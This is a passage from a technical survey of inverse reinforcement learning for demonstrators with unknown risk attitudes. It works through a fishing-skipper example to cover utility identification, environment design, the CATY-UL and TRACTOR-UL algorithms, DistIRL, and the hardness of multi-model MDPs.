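The skipper must also trust the odds the learner gives her. A risk-neutral skipper who thinks every uncertain catch is only 63 per cent as likely as the learner claims would take the sure 4 at q = 0.5 and switch to the 10 after the reduction, just as prospect theory predicts. If the learner settles the outcome with dice she can inspect, mistaken beliefs become a much less likely explanation for the switch.

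### What full identification requires

Lazzati and Metelli prove that a learner can identify U uniquely if it receives the set of all deterministic policies that maximise expected utility in each environment, for every possible combination of starting state, transition probabilities and reward. This result, their Proposition 4.5, holds for any state space with at least three states, any action space with at least two actions, any horizon H of at least two steps, and any continuous, strictly increasing U with U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H.

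The gamble questions help explain why this is possible, because both choices are optimal at the exact switching point, so the set of optimal policies reveals the ratio without error. A starting state, a winning state and a losing state are enough for such a question. A single gamble can't cover the whole range of returns, because the first reward depends only on the action and each reward is at most 1. But the learner can link overlapping gambles. With two steps, it could use gambles between 0 and 1, between 0.5 and 1.5, and between 1 and 2.

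No real learner could collect all this information, because there are infinitely many environments and a demonstrator normally shows only one of the optimal policies in each. The number of environments is the greater obstacle, since seeing one optimal choice at every value of q would be enough to reveal the switching point. Lazzati and Metelli describe multiple environments only as a possible solution, and the proposition doesn't establish how much a learner can infer from ten environments or which ten it should choose.

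The proposition also assumes that the learner knows the reward. It therefore supports the second stage of the procedure, but does not show whether errors from the first stage will be small enough.

### Several environments with a risk-neutral demonstrator

Research on risk-neutral demonstrators reached similar conclusions earlier. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, credit Amin and Singh (2016) with showing that a learner that designs its own tasks can identify a reward that depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues (2021) and Rolland and colleagues (2022) studied learners that observe experts in different environments but don't choose the environments. According to Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, both showed that these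 observations identify the reward up to a constant under certain conditions.

For two environments and a demonstrator who follows the exponential choice rule, such a condition follows from the earlier result about shaping. A wrong reward can explain the behaviour in both environments only if it differs from the true one by a shaping term in each. There must then be functions Φ₁ and Φ₂ such that, for every state and action,

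Φ₁(s) − γ Σ p₁(s′ | s, a) Φ₁(s′) = Φ₂(s) − γ Σ p₂(s′ | s, a) Φ₂(s′).

Setting both functions to the same constant always satisfies this equation and adds the same amount to every reward. If there are no other solutions, the two environments identify the reward up to an additive constant.

In the harbour, a noisy risk-neutral skipper goes offshore 73 per cent of the time when the chance of finding the shoal is 50 per cent, and 27 per cent of the time when it is 30 per cent. The difference in value between her two headings falls from 1 to −1. Since lowering the probability by 0.2 lowers this difference by 2, the shoal must be worth 10 more than empty water. The shaped reward that made both places worth 5 can't explain this change.

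These two environments still don't satisfy the condition. The learner could add 3 to the value of both offshore places and subtract 3 from the reward for heading offshore, and the skipper would behave the same way whatever the odds. The learner would need an environment that changes something else, such as one where the inshore route sometimes leads to empty water. Larian and colleagues similarly prove that even unlimited feedback from one MDP can leave the reward ambiguous, and that a new environment helps only if its dynamics add constraints the learner doesn't already have.

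None of this corrects a wrong assumption about risk. Suppose the skipper's choices are noisy and her utility is the square root of her catch. With the same two sets of odds, she goes offshore 40 and 26 per cent of the time. A risk-neutral learner infers that the shoal is worth 3.16 more than empty water, but this is the difference in her utility, not in her catch. The inferred reward fits her behaviour at every value of q, so changing the odds further will never reveal the mistake.

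Adding the deterministic two-day choice does expose it, but only if the learner checks how well its model fits. In the earlier example, she took the bay 60 per cent of the time in the gamble and 42 per cent in the two-day choice. If the learner fits one risk-neutral reward to equal amounts of data from both, it predicts about 49 and 47 per cent. It would conclude that she is almost indifferent in both environments, although she has a clear tendency in each.

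### Choosing the next environment

A learner with a limited budget of questions needs a rule for choosing the next one. Kleine Buening and colleagues choose the environment in which the learner's current beliefs would serve it worst. For each environment, they find the policy with the smallest expected loss compared with someone who knows the true reward, where the expectation is over the learner's beliefs. They then pick the environment in which this loss is largest:

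max over environments T of min over policies π of E[best value in T − value of π in T].

In their maze example, an expert walks to the nearest of three goals while avoiding squares of lava. Watching the expert repeatedly in the same maze would reveal only one goal. Their algorithm chose three mazes in turn and recovered all three goals and most of the lava squares. They also tested the approach on continuous mazes and simulated robots, and report that it needed fewer demonstrations and that the learned rewards worked better in unfamiliar environments.

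Their learner assumes a risk-neutral expert, but the same criterion can be used to choose gambles. Suppose the reward is known and the learner thinks U(4)/U(10) is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If q is very low or very high, the learner already knows what the skipper would want and expects to lose little. Its expected loss is largest when q equals its average estimate of the ratio, which is 0.5. Her answers then move this average, and so the next q, to 0.75, 0.625 and 0.6875. Under a uniform belief, the criterion therefore gives the halving rule from the earlier table.

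Cheng and colleagues apply the idea to a demonstrator whose costs and attitude to risk are both unknown, assuming that the true combination is on a finite list. After each choice the agent makes, the learner lowers its confidence in each candidate according to how costly that choice would be under that candidate. To choose the next environment, it takes the two leading candidates, calculates the regret under each of taking the other's best action, and picks the environment where the product of the two regrets is largest. If the skipper would switch at 55 per cent under one leading candidate and at 63 per cent under the other, the best environment has q halfway between them, at 59 per cent.

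They prove that for any two different candidates, some one-period environment leads to different choices. This result depends on their model of risk, so it doesn't show that the deterministic stage is unnecessary in general. Their candidates use spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaRs. These measures give extra weight to bad outcomes according to their rank, so varying the odds can separate that weighting from the costs. With a utility function U, a one-period choice depends on the reward r only through U(r), so no set of odds can separate U from r. The learner then needs choices in which rewards add up over several steps.

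The environment also needs at least three different costs. With only two, every candidate minimises the chance of the higher one, whatever its attitude to risk.

In the main one-period simulation, Cheng and colleagues used 36 candidates, 500 possible environments and an agent that always answered optimally. The learner eventually identified the agent from random questions, but this took up to 5,000 rounds. It was much faster with designed questions. A higher learning rate made the learner confident sooner, but too high a rate could make it settle on the wrong candidate. Learning was slower when the learner also had to find the agent's discount factor over an infinite horizon.

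They also prove that one question can be enough if the costs are known. To separate L candidates, the learner needs a menu of L options involving 2L + 1 possible losses, designed so that each candidate prefers a different option. Even if the costs in their simulation had been known, separating its 36 candidates would have taken a menu of up to 36 gambles over 73 losses, and few people could choose reliably from a menu that large.

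### Noisy answers

Halving the range is efficient only when the answers are reliable. If the square-root skipper follows the exponential choice rule, she gives the expected answer 60 per cent of the time at q = 0.5, 59 per cent at 0.75, 51 per cent at 0.625 and 54 per cent at 0.6875. The probability that all four answers are as expected is about 10 per cent. Halving makes mistakes more likely because it moves towards questions on which she is almost indifferent. A mistake at 0.625 would matter little, because the true ratio is 0.632, but a mistake at 0.5 would exclude the true value and no later answer could correct this.

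It is safer to ask fewer distinct questions and repeat each one many times. Under the exponential rule, the log odds that she gambles rise linearly with q and equal zero at the true ratio. The learner can therefore ask repeatedly at q = 0.5 and q = 0.75, then find where the line through the two results crosses zero. It can also use the slope to estimate how noisy her choices are. But to get the standard error of the ratio down to 0.03, the learner would need over 200 answers at each value of q.

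*A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and Wei, 2026) uses many different questions instead. A distortion riskmetric averages losses after transforming their probabilities. Distortion riskmetrics include CVaR and measures of spread, such as the distance between two quantiles. As in Cheng and colleagues' method, the learner has a list of candidates and usually asks the question that best separates the two leading ones. Occasionally, it picks two candidates at random instead.

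The main change is that when two candidates disagree about a question, the learner uses the answer to multiply the odds between them by a fixed factor, about 1.22 in the simulations. The size of the regret doesn't matter, so a single surprising answer can't eliminate a candidate. If the agent follows its true preference 60 per cent of the time, 100 questions that separate the true candidate from a particular rival will typically favour the true one by about 55 to 1, although the rival would still be ahead about 2 per cent of the time.

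Liu and colleagues simulated 19 candidates with questions based on 100 stocks from the S&P 500. Their algorithm provisionally identified the agent's preference after about 100 rounds when 60 per cent of the agent's answers followed it, and converged faster at 90 per cent. They also prove that the probability assigned to the wrong candidates eventually falls exponentially with the number of questions m. With high probability, it is at most

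(L − 1) exp(−cm + O(√(m log m))),

where L is the number of candidates and c is a positive constant. They contrast this with Cheng and colleagues' method, whose error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of questions, though that method has to identify more components.

The evidence for success after 100 rounds comes from the simulations, all of which used artificial agents, and not from this guarantee. The proof relies only on the pairs picked at random, which make up 1 per cent of the questions in the simulations. With 19 candidates and 60 per cent consistency, c is about 0.0000023, and at 95 per cent confidence the bound is uninformative until the learner has asked over three trillion questions.

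One hundred questions is already a lot for a person. Liu and colleagues mention fatigue as one reason for inconsistent answers, so a longer questionnaire may produce worse data. Their method also assumes that, on every question, the agent is more likely than not to give the answer that fits its preference. If a person consistently misreads small probabilities, more answers will make the learner more confident in the wrong candidate.

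### Attitudes that shift between environments

Using several environments helps only if the same U applies in all of them. Lazzati and Metelli's extension of their model to several environments keeps only the utilities that explain the behaviour in every one. If the skipper is more cautious with large catches than any single curve allows, or responds to how the learner describes a gamble, there may be no such utility. A learner that tolerates some error would then find a compromise utility that describes none of her choices well.

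A consistency check can reveal this before the learner combines the data. For any utility function with U(0) = 0,

U(4)/U(25) = U(4)/U(10) × U(10)/U(25).

The learner can measure all three ratios with separate gambles. For the square-root skipper, the two shorter comparisons each give 0.63 and the longer one gives 0.4, which is their product. A skipper who follows prospect theory with the 1992 estimates would switch at 55 per cent in both shorter comparisons. Expected utility theory then predicts that she will switch at 30 per cent in the longer one, but she would switch at about 12 per cent. No single U can therefore explain her answers, though the check doesn't show whether the stakes or the decision weights caused the failure.

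Another simple test is to multiply all the catches by ten. Power utilities and CVaR predict the same switching points as before, but exponential utility with a = 0.2 predicts that the skipper will give up a sure 40 only for an almost certain 100.

To test for framing, the learner can describe the same totals in two ways. It might offer the skipper a choice between 4 for certain and a chance of 10 on one day, and on another give her 10 and offer a choice between losing 6 for certain and risking all 10. If her utility depends only on the total return, she should choose the same way both times, but under prospect theory the second description can move her reference point and reverse her choice.

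If the demonstrator's attitude to risk shifts, the learner should measure that attitude under conditions close to those in which it will use the result. If the learner needs to predict multi-step behaviour, it should include some multi-step environments, because one-off gambles were an unreliable guide to choices over five steps in Lazzati and Metelli's survey.

The learner may not be able to create the environments it needs. Cheng and colleagues point out that a learner studying safe driving can't make other cars ignore the laws of physics. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest small changes such as moving an object or adding an obstacle, and note that different cars, locations or times of day can also count as different environments. Such variation may be enough to test a conclusion even if it is too limited to identify U.

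### When the true model is not among the candidates

Both questionnaire methods need a list of candidates, and a real person may not match any of them. Cheng and colleagues tested this with 21 candidate CVaR levels and an agent whose level, 0.24, was halfway between two of them. The learner had difficulty at first when given designed questions but then settled on the closest level, whereas it did not settle on any level when given random questions. Liu and colleagues obtained similar results. For example, when an agent averaged the worst 5 per cent of cases, the algorithm chose the candidate that averages the worst 10 per cent.

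These tests are undemanding because the list included a similar model for each true model. Distortion riskmetrics, like coherent risk measures, rank gambles the same way regardless of how much the agent has already earned, so no list of them can represent someone who becomes less risk-averse as her earnings grow.

Suppose the learner considers only CVaR levels as candidates, but the skipper has a square-root utility. If the learner always asks her to choose between a sure 4 and a chance of 10, it will become almost certain that she averages the worst 61 per cent of cases, because that candidate correctly predicts her answers to all such questions. High confidence means only that one candidate predicted her choices better than the others it considered.

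The learner can guard against this by setting aside a few environments that differ from those it used to choose between the candidates, and predicting her behaviour in them before observing it. For example, the harbour choice with 9 already landed would show that the CVaR candidate predicts her behaviour wrongly.

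## Estimating a utility function from demonstrations

Lazzati and Metelli give two algorithms for turning demonstrations from suitable environments into a utility function. CATY-UL tests whether a proposed utility function fits the demonstrations, and TRACTOR-UL searches for one that does. Both assume that the learner knows the reward, and both must compute what an agent with a given utility function would do.

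### Planning with a running total

The usual way to solve an MDP is to work backwards from the last step and store the best achievable value of each state. With a curved U, a state has no single value, because the harbour is worth something different to a skipper who has already landed 9. Lazzati and Metelli use a method that Bäuerle and Rieder proposed in 2014, which adds the running total y to the state:

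- the agent starts in (s₀, 0);
- action a takes it from (s, y) to (s′, y + r(s, a)) with probability p(s′ | s, a);
- it receives nothing until the last step, which pays U(y + r(s, a)).

The expected payoff is E[U(G)], so ordinary backward induction works again, and the best policy depends only on the state, the time step and the total reward so far.

Suppose the square-root skipper lands 9 or nothing with equal probability in the first step, chooses a heading in the second and fishes in the third. The planner treats the harbour as two states, one for each catch so far. In (harbour, 9), it stores an expected utility of 3.68 and the choice "offshore". In (harbour, 0), it stores 2 and "inshore". The average of the two utilities is 2.84, which is the best expected utility at the start.

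Two possible first catches and three possible last catches give six possible final totals: 0, 4, 9, 10, 13 and 19. If every step can add one of two amounts, there can be 2^H totals after H steps, or over a billion after 30 steps. The number stays small only when many sums coincide. For example, a skipper who lands either 1 or nothing each day has 31 possible totals after 30 days.

Rounding the rewards makes some of their sums equal. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a three-day trip can yield a catch worth 0.13 or nothing on the first day, 0.29 or nothing on the second and 0.58 or nothing on the third. The trip then has eight possible totals. Rounding the three values to the nearest multiple of 0.25 gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, which leaves only five possible totals: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

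If each reward is at most 1 and the grid has width ε₀, there are about H/ε₀ possible totals over H steps, so S ordinary states become about SH/ε₀ enlarged ones. With ten places, 30 days and a grid width of 0.1, the planner handles about 3,000 states at each step instead of up to ten billion.

Each reward changes by at most ε₀/2, so the total changes by at most Hε₀/2. If the slope of U never exceeds L, a policy's expected utility changes by at most LHε₀/2. The guarantees for both algorithms rely on such a limit on the slope. Strictly, this excludes the skipper's √G, which is infinitely steep at zero, though a learner could replace the curve near zero with a straight line.

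### The compatibility gap

Lazzati and Metelli measure how badly a utility fits by the expected utility that the demonstrator gave up:

C(U) = (best achievable E[U(G)]) − (demonstrator's E[U(G)]).

The gap is zero exactly when U belongs to the feasible set. With several environments, the learner adds up the gaps.

In the harbour example, a skipper can take a sure 4 inshore or an even chance of 10 or 0 offshore. If we set U(0) = 0 and U(10) = 10, going offshore has an expected utility of 5 under every candidate utility function. For a skipper who always heads inshore, the gap is therefore 5 − U(4) if U(4) is below 5, and zero otherwise.

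| Candidate | U(4) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Square root, √(10G) | 6.32 | 0 |
| Straight line, G | 4 | 1 |
| Square, G²/10 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

The idea comes from work on risk-neutral demonstrators. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a reward is feasible with the same kind of gap. One reason was a proof that no algorithm learns the feasible set efficiently when there are very many states, even if rewards and transitions are linear in known features. A graded measure also suits imperfect demonstrators, since the learner can accept gaps within a stated range.

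A small gap can be misleading, however. Suppose the scale runs up to U(30) = 30 but no trip in the record can yield more than 10. A utility that rises only to 0.1 at a catch of 10 has a gap of at most 0.1 whatever the skipper does, because its values for the available returns barely differ. Dividing the gap by the best achievable expected utility corrects for this. Lazzati and Metelli used this relative gap to compare utilities on their participants' answers.

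### Testing a utility with CATY-UL

CATY-UL takes a candidate utility, a tolerance Δ, a grid width and, for each environment, the known reward and a set of demonstrated runs. It also needs estimates of the transition probabilities. To get these, the learner samples every combination of state, action and time step equally often from a simulator. The test then has four steps:

1. Record the candidate's values at the grid points.
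2. Compute the return of each demonstrated run and build up the distribution of returns on the grid. A return between two grid points counts partly towards each, so on a grid of whole numbers a return of 4.3 adds 0.7 of a run to 4 and 0.3 to 5. Averaging U over this distribution estimates the demonstrator's expected utility.
3. Plan in the enlarged state space to estimate the best achievable expected utility.
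4. Subtract the demonstrator's value from the best one, add up the differences over the environments, and accept the candidate if the sum is at most Δ.

With enough data, CATY-UL accepts every utility whose true total gap is at most Δ − ε and rejects every one whose gap exceeds Δ + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. It may accept or reject utilities whose gap is between those limits. The next table shows how much data is enough in each of N environments, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. A is the number of actions.

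| | Demonstrated runs | Transition samples |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate utility | N²H²/ε² | N²SAH⁴/ε² |
| Any number of candidates with slope at most L | N⁴H⁴L²/ε⁴ | N²S²AH⁵/ε² |

Halving ε therefore requires four times as many demonstrations for one candidate and 16 times as many for a whole family. Doubling the horizon multiplies the required demonstrations by the same factors, and the transition samples by 16 or 32.

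The bounds worsen as the number of environments, N, grows because the gaps are added up. To keep the error in the sum below ε, the learner must estimate each gap to within about ε/N. If the target is instead a fixed average error per environment, ε grows in proportion to N, and N drops out of every entry in the table. However, a good average can then hide a large misfit in one environment.

These are worst-case bounds, and the parameter settings used to prove them are far from practical. The theorem for a family of utilities sets the grid width to ε²/(72HL²N²). With one environment (N = 1), five steps (H = 5), a slope limit of L = 10 and an accuracy of ε = 0.5, the grid needs about 720,000 points. The payments in Lazzati and Metelli's survey were all multiples of €10, so about 500 points could represent every total exactly.

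### Searching for a utility with TRACTOR-UL

CATY-UL needs someone to propose the candidates. TRACTOR-UL instead starts from any utility and repeatedly changes it to reduce the gap. If η(y) is the probability of return y, expected utility is the sum of η(y)U(y), so the gap equals

Σ [η\*(y) − η_E(y)] U(y),

where η\* belongs to the best policy under U and η_E to the demonstrator. The gap shrinks if the learner lowers U at returns that the best policy reaches more often than she does and raises it at returns that she reaches more often.

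The algorithm needs the same data as CATY-UL, plus a starting utility, a step size α, a number of rounds T and a number of simulated runs K. In each round, it does the following:

1. Find the best policy for the current U in every environment, using the enlarged state space.
2. Simulate K runs of each policy to estimate η\*.
3. Subtract η_E and add up the differences over the environments. The result is the gradient g.
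4. Replace U with U − αg, and then move to the nearest utility that never falls, has slope at most L, and satisfies U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H.

The last operation is a projection, and the final answer is the average of the utilities from all the rounds.

In the harbour, the returns are 0, 4 and 10. Start from the straight line, U = (0, 4, 10), with a slope limit of 2. The best policy under this utility goes offshore, so η\* = (½, 0, ½), while the skipper's own distribution is η_E = (0, 1, 0). The gradient is (½, −1, ½), and a step of size 1 gives

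(0, 4, 10) − (½, −1, ½) = (−½, 5, 9½).

The projection resets the two end values to 0 and 10 and leaves the middle value unchanged. The new utility is (0, 5, 10), which makes the two headings equally good and reduces the gap to zero.

A step of size 0.1 would have needed ten rounds to get there. A step of size 10 would have pushed U(4) to 14, and the slope limit would have brought it back to 8, which also fits. Overshooting does no harm here because there is only one environment and the feasible set is wide.

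In a second harbour, the chance of finding the shoal is 65 per cent and the square-root skipper goes offshore. Her choice there implies U(4) ≤ 6.5, so only values from 5 to 6.5 fit both harbours. With a step of 1, the search still moves from 4 to 5, which fits. With a step of 10, it jumps from 4 to 8, which is too high for the second harbour, then drops to 0, which is too low for the first. It keeps alternating between 8 and 0, and the average of the rounds tends to 4, which doesn't fit. More environments narrow the range of values that fit, so the steps have to be smaller.

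Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final utility has a total gap of at most ε after a number of rounds proportional to N⁴H⁴L²/ε⁴. The proof uses the larger of the two sample sizes in the table and a step size proportional to 1/N. It assumes that the algorithm computes the projection exactly and that some utility within the slope limit makes all the demonstrations optimal. The proof bounds only the gap, so the final utility may still be far from the demonstrator's own.

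### What the experiments found

Lazzati and Metelli ran TRACTOR-UL on the answers of one arbitrarily chosen participant in their survey. They used 70 rounds, 10,000 simulated runs per estimate, a slope limit of 10, three starting utilities, and step sizes from 0.01 to 10,000.

A step of 100 worked best, whereas the formula in the proof would give about 6.7 for 70 rounds and a grid of 0.01. Steps below 5 hardly changed the utility, so the best policy stayed the same and the next gradient pointed in the same direction. Steps of 10,000 did worse. Lazzati and Metelli say large steps helped because many utilities fitted this single environment, including some at the edge of the permitted set, and because the projection cancelled most of each change.

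The starting point had little effect on the general shape of the fitted curve but did affect where it ended up. One of the fitted utilities was completely flat between €1,000 and €3,000. This would mean that the participant saw no benefit in an extra €2,000, which is hard to believe. The curve is more likely flat there because the answers contain little information about large totals.

The simulations used randomly generated MDPs with up to 1,000 states and 20 actions, and each run used either 5 or 20 environments. The demonstrators' choices were somewhat noisy and followed an S-shaped utility, which favours risk at low returns and caution at high ones. The number of rounds needed to reach a given gap rose with the number of environments but not with the number of states or actions, as the theory predicts. Each round took longer in larger MDPs because planning took longer.

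The best step size in these runs was 1. Lazzati and Metelli attribute the drop from 100 to the smaller feasible set that several environments leave. That agrees with the two-harbour calculation, but the best step was also 1 in their simulations with one environment. Those simulations also used different MDPs and demonstrators from the survey, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of adding environments. Lazzati and Metelli report only the gap, not how close the fitted utilities came to the S-shaped ones that generated the data.

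### When the reward is unknown too

Both algorithms require a known reward, because without it the learner can't compute a single running total. To cover every possible reward, the state would have to contain the whole history of states and actions. A learner with a short list of candidate rewards could build a separate enlarged process for each and run the same test on every pair of reward and utility. But many pairs may pass the test, because the same curvature can be attributed to either the reward or the utility.

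Lazzati and Metelli left the joint problem to future work. Their 2026 follow-up, which Wu and colleagues describe, matches the demonstrator's distribution of returns directly but still assumes a known reward in its main formulation. Other methods, such as those of Singh and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, estimate costs and risk attitude together, but represent risk attitude with a risk measure instead of a utility function over the total return.

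### Distributional IRL

By contrast, Wu and colleagues' method, DistIRL, fixes the attitude to risk in advance and learns the reward, which it treats as random. The same action in the same state can yield different rewards on different occasions, and DistIRL estimates their whole distribution.

The method compares returns by first-order stochastic dominance. One distribution of returns dominates another if, for every amount z, it is no more likely to fall at or below z. Everyone whose utility rises with the return then likes it at least as much, however cautious they are. DistIRL measures how far the expert's returns fall short of dominating those of the learner's policy:

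∫ max(0, F_E(z) − F_π(z)) dz,

where F_E(z) and F_π(z) are the probabilities that the expert's and the learner's returns are at most z.

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the reward distribution. The policy update improves a chosen risk measure of the return, by default the average of the worst 5 per cent of cases, with a bonus for keeping actions random. The reward update reduces the dominance violation while keeping the distribution near a prior. Training uses a fixed set of demonstrations, with no further access to the environment. Wu and colleagues prove that about 1/ε² iterations bring the average squared gradient of the reward objective below ε. This shows that training approaches a stationary point, but they don't claim that it finds the true reward.

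The choice of risk measure strongly affects what the learner infers. Under the true catches, a sure 4 doesn't dominate an even chance of 10 or 0, because the gamble is better by 6 in half the cases, which makes the violation 3. A risk-neutral learner would go offshore and then reduce the violation by lowering the shoal's reward. A learner that averages the worst 5 per cent of outcomes goes inshore as the skipper does, so there is no violation and it keeps the true reward.

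However, the skipper does go offshore from the harbour with a 65 per cent chance of the shoal. A learner that averages the worst 5 per cent of outcomes values this gamble at its worse outcome, which is empty water. Leaving aside the prior and the randomness bonus, it can fit her choice only by assigning empty water a reward at least as high as the bay's.

Wu and colleagues first tested DistIRL on a small grid with two attractive goals, one of which gave a random reward. A risk-averse agent chose the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. DistIRL recovered both goals and the variance of the random one, while a Bayesian method that uses only expected returns did not recover the variance. But a lower average reward at the random goal would also explain why the agent avoided it, so the result depends on the assumed risk aversion as well as the data.

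They also applied it to 159 behaviour sequences from mice whose dopamine levels had been recorded. The average inferred rewards correlated with average dopamine at about 0.3, and a skewed reward distribution matched the recordings better than a symmetric one.

The largest test used simulated robots that risked a penalty for unsafe movement. The half-cheetah, for example, had a 10 per cent chance of losing 70 points whenever it ran too fast. Each method learned from ten demonstrations by a risk-averse expert. The table gives average scores over five runs. ValueDICE is an imitation method based on expected returns.

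| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistIRL | 3,469 | 886 | 1,526 |
| Behaviour cloning | 2,828 | 346 | 1,321 |
| ValueDICE | 1,259 | 260 | 798 |
| Expert | 3,540 | 892 | 1,478 |

When Wu and colleagues replaced the dominance loss with one that matches only average returns, the score on a version of HalfCheetah fell from 1 to 0.22, on a scale from the worst variant to the best. This is good evidence that the full distribution of returns helps with imitating a cautious expert. It is weaker evidence about inferring the expert's attitude to risk, because the experts and the learner were all trained with a CVaR objective. Wu and colleagues report that other risk measures also work if they aren't too far from the expert's, and they leave learning the measure from demonstrations to future work.

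### Choosing one utility from the feasible set

If many utilities fit the demonstrations, the learner still has to act on one of them. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing ways of choosing a reward into three groups. "Best-case" methods take any feasible reward, with no guarantee that it is the right one. "Worst-case" methods choose the policy whose largest possible loss over the feasible set is smallest. "On-average" methods minimise the expected loss under some weighting of the candidates. The paper deals only with rewards, but the same choices arise for utilities.

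TRACTOR-UL is a best-case method in this sense. In the first harbour, it may return U(4) = 5, although any value from 5 up to 10 fits if there is no slope limit. Suppose the learner must now choose a heading for the skipper when the chance of finding the shoal is q. With U(4) = 5, it sends the skipper offshore when q exceeds 50 per cent, whereas the real skipper would wait until 63 per cent.

A worst-case learner picks the option with the smaller maximum possible loss. Going inshore could lose up to 10q − 5 and going offshore up to 10 − 10q, so the learner switches to offshore when q reaches 75 per cent. Fixing U(0) and U(H) already bounds the loss for utilities, but rewards need an artificial bound because their feasible set is unlimited, and so is the possible loss. Finding the worst case is computationally hard in general, and the result can be very conservative.

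Averaging is simpler because expected utility is linear in U. The policy with the smallest average loss is the best policy under the average utility function, called the centroid, so the learner plans only once. The average of feasible utilities is also feasible, since a policy that is best under each of them is best under their average. If every value of U(4) from 5 to 10 has equal weight, the centroid has U(4) = 7.5 and the learner again switches at 75 per cent.

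Equal weighting isn't neutral, because the result depends on what is weighted and which utilities are allowed. If the learner gives equal weight to the exponents of all the power utilities that fit, the average value of U(4) is 7.2 and the switch comes at 72 per cent. With the slope limit of 2 from the gradient example, the feasible values of U(4) run only from 5 to 8, and weighting them equally gives 65 per cent. That is close to the skipper's own 63 per cent only because the limit happened to suit her.

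Lazzati and Metelli found a related problem with rewards. If every reward in a cube has equal weight, some policies are more likely than others to be optimal before the learner receives any data. They propose weights that make all deterministic policies equally likely to be optimal at that stage, and derive a formula for the resulting centroid. These weights are reasonable for a learner with no prior information about the task. But if the skipper had a 95 per cent chance of finding the shoal, most people would expect her to go offshore, and a learner with that information should use it.

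### Checks for a bad fit

A large gap can mean that the utility is wrong or that the demonstrator makes mistakes. A skipper with square-root utility who follows the exponential choice rule heads offshore 40 per cent of the time in the first harbour, so her relative gap is about 8 per cent even under her own utility. The learner can simulate a demonstrator with the fitted utility and a plausible amount of noise to check whether the observed gap is unusually large.

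If no utility function reduces the total gap to that level, the model may be wrong. Suppose a skipper goes offshore when the chance of the shoal is 50 per cent but stays inshore when it is 65 per cent. The first choice requires U(4) ≤ 5 and the second requires U(4) ≥ 6.5, so the total gap is at least 1.5 under every utility function. TRACTOR-UL would still return a curve, and only the remaining gap would show the problem.

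A small gap needs checking too. For three of Lazzati and Metelli's 15 participants, the straight line (risk-neutral), the square root (risk-averse) and the square (risk-seeking) all had relative gaps of about 1 per cent. Trying only the square root would have made its good fit look like evidence of risk aversion. Comparing a few very different curves, or restarting the search from different utilities, quickly exposes this problem.

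Averages over people can also hide poor fits. The square-root utility had the lowest average gap in the survey, but its gap was 25 per cent for the participant on whom Lazzati and Metelli ran TRACTOR-UL. The utility derived from that participant's answers about one-off gambles had a gap of 2 per cent.

The most demanding check tests the fitted utility in environments that the learner did not use for fitting. A utility with U(4) = 5 explains the first harbour perfectly. When the chance of the shoal rises to 60 per cent, the gamble has a value of 6 under this utility, which predicts that the skipper will go offshore. She stays inshore, for a value of 5, so her choice falls short of the best achievable value by 1, or 17 per cent.

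## The difficulty of finding one policy for several decision processes

Lazzati and Metelli assume that the demonstrator knows which environment she is in, so their algorithms plan separately in each one. Planning becomes much harder when one policy has to serve several environments that the agent can't tell apart. This problem may arise for a demonstrator who doesn't know which environment she is in, or for a learner that has to act somewhere unfamiliar.

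### One set of orders for two tides

A multi-model MDP is a collection of MDPs with the same states and actions, in which model m has a probability λₘ of being the true one. The value of a policy π is its average return over the models:

ρ(π) = Σ λₘ Eₘ[G | π]

The task is to find the policy with the highest value. Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, look for a single deterministic Markovian policy for all the models. They argue that such policies are easier to compute, analyse and use. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, adds that a history-dependent policy may have to track everything that has happened, and that a randomised one may be hard to explain to a doctor choosing a treatment.

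Suppose the skipper sails by written orders that tell her which way to turn at each of two buoys. The tide ebbs on half the days and floods on the rest, and she can't tell which tide it is. On an ebb tide, two left turns take her to the bay, where she catches 4. On a flood tide, two right turns take her to the shoal, where she catches 10. Any wrong turn puts her on a mudbank for the day.

| Orders | Ebb tide | Flood tide | Average |
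|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Right, right | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| One turn each way | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best orders average 5, while a skipper who could see the tide would average 7.

In an ordinary MDP, a planner can work backwards from the last step, because the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. When one policy has to serve several decision processes, the best action does depend on this. If the orders are to turn left at the first buoy, the boat reaches the second buoy only on an ebb tide, so it should turn left there too. If the orders are to turn right at the first buoy, it should also turn right at the second. The planner has to choose the two turns together, which is easy with two buoys, but with S states, A actions and T steps there are A^(ST) deterministic policies.

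### A logic puzzle as a set of decision processes

The standard proof that this problem is hard starts from 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause has three parts, called literals, as in "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a proposed assignment is quick to check, but a fast method for finding one could also be used to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

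Brown (2022), in *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games*, turns a list of clauses into a list of MDPs:

1. Each variable becomes a state, and there is one extra state called "done".
2. The actions in each variable's state are "true" and "false". A policy that always takes the same action in the same state is therefore an assignment.
3. Each clause becomes an MDP that starts in the state of the clause's first variable. If the action makes that literal true, the agent earns 1 and moves to "done", where it earns nothing more. Otherwise it moves to the state of the clause's next variable.
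4. The run ends after three steps.

Suppose the clause is "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" and the policy answers "false" at x₁ and "true" at x₂ and x₃. The agent fails at x₁ and x₂, then earns 1 at x₃. It would earn 0 only if it answered "false" at x₃ instead.

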